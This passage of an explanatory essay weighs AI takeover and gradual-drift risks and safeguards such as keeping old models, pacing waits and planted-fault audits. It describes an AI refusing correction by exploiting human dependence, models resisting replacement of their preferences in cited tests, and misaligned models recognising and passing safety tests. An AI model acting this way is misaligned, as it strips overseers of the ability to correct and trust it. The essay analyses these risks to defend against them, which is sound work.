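A takeover could also become possible because people had lost abilities, even if the AI had gained none. Selsam believes that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research that models drive. One sign of the pressure is that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but if the engineers read only as much code as they used to ship, they would read about an eighth of what they ship now. AI can help with the reading, but then people depend on AI to understand what AI wrote.

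Such dependence could make a working off-switch useless. Suppose a company relies on AI to run its servers, find security flaws and pay its suppliers. Switching the AI off for an hour does little harm today because the staff can take over. Ten years later, nobody on the staff has done those jobs, and switching the AI off would stop the company for months. An AI with modest abilities could then refuse a correction and expect managers to give in. Dependence raises the chance of success in the takeover formula without any change that a test of the model could find.

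But a company that buys AI services from several competing developers could lose one of them and keep going, unless the systems acted together or shared the same fault. An AI that people already rely on might also have little reason to seize power, since it could get much of what it wanted by asking or persuading, as Grace suggested. In that case, the more likely result is the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, without a takeover.

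Dependence is also easier to see than hidden values. A company can switch off its AI for a day and find out what stops working. But companies may not run these drills, because each one costs money and competitors can skip them.

The three routes can combine. A drifted model that gave slightly biased advice might help produce a similar successor, at a company whose staff could no longer check the advice. The combination is more worrying than any one route, but more things have to go wrong for it to happen, so people have more chances to stop it.

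### Which safeguards help on both paths?

Some protections work mainly against either gradual drift or sudden takeover. Tests for flattery do little to reveal a model that is waiting to seize power, and securing a company's servers does nothing about bad advice that the model is allowed to send out. Developers with limited time might reasonably start with protections that work against both dangers.

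Keeping old models, along with a tested way of returning to them, is one of these. It lets developers undo the damage from drift. After an attempted takeover, it lets them rebuild from a version they trust more, provided the AI could not reach the stored copies. People must also still be able to run the old version. If a company has redesigned its products around the new model's abilities, going back may be very hard commercially, even if it is technically easy.

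Developers can also stop a model from choosing its successor's training data or being the only judge of its successor's behaviour. This would block the simplest way for a model to pass on its preferences, whether they came from careless drift or a deliberate plan. Using another developer's model as the judge helps less than it might because models share blind spots, so people or programs that don't rely on a model's opinion have to do some of the checks.

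Pu and colleagues call for a paired comparison when the method of improvement itself changes. Developers would take one version of a system and continue it twice on equal budgets, once with the new method and once with the old. They would then compare the two for honesty, safety and ease of correction as well as ability, to show any drift the new method had caused. According to their survey, evaluations of reused improvement methods have focused on gains in ability.

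A model that holds firmly to its values should drift less, but if those values are wrong, it may also resist correction. In Hao and Ho's tests, models trained to identify with their preferences rejected a plan to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often than the original models did. Developers therefore need models that are both stable and open to correction. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits included openness to correction, and its effects partly survived later harmful training. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown that a model would keep both qualities through hundreds of updates.

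### Would waiting between models help?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait is part of a plan for legislation that also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

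The wait would matter most when progress was fastest. If each new model takes six months to build and work stops during the wait, 60 to 90 days makes the cycle a third to a half longer. If each takes one month, the cycle becomes three to four times as long. Even if building a model took no time, the wait would allow only four to six new models a year. The real delay would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait.

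Sixty days is long enough to run tens of thousands of automated prompts, have people compare the new model's answers with an old model's, and try hard to break its safeguards. It is too short to learn how years of use would change the people who rate the model. The wait is therefore suited to finding faults that developers know how to look for, including most of the everyday drift described earlier.

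The rule would have to define "much stronger", which raises the baseline problem again. Ten updates that each made a model 5% better would together make it 63% better, and a developer could skip every wait by calling each update small. Regulators could avoid this by measuring from the last model that went through a wait. They would still need a reliable measure of strength, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

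Anthropic has already had this difficulty with its own safety policy, which sets a warning threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less certain in its private report, and how METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A pacing rule with a similar trigger would lead to the same dispute each time, and a company's schedule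 would depend on the outcome.

Selsam welcomes outside oversight but argues that pacing alone will not limit the long-term risk enough, because models will recognise the tests. Ninety days of testing would not expose a misaligned model that can pass every test.

This is a strong objection to treating the wait as proof of safety, but a weaker one to waiting at all. Developers could use the time to improve security, find new ways of examining a model's internals or practise running their systems without the model, which could all help even if the tests could not be trusted. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was using the time this way. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

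According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano thinks current progress could lead to an AI takeover within six to 12 months, and he calls for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Under this condition, work would not restart merely because 90 days had passed. But if alignment can't be measured well, nobody can say when the pause should end, and the companies that lose most from it will press for an early decision.

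A pause could instead end when developers pass a test of their ability to find faults in a model. One team would secretly train a fault into the model, such as a slight bias in its advice about its successors, and another team would have to find it within a fixed time. Failing the test would be a clear reason to extend the pause, but passing would be weaker evidence for ending it, because the team would have found only the kind of fault that somebody had thought to plant.
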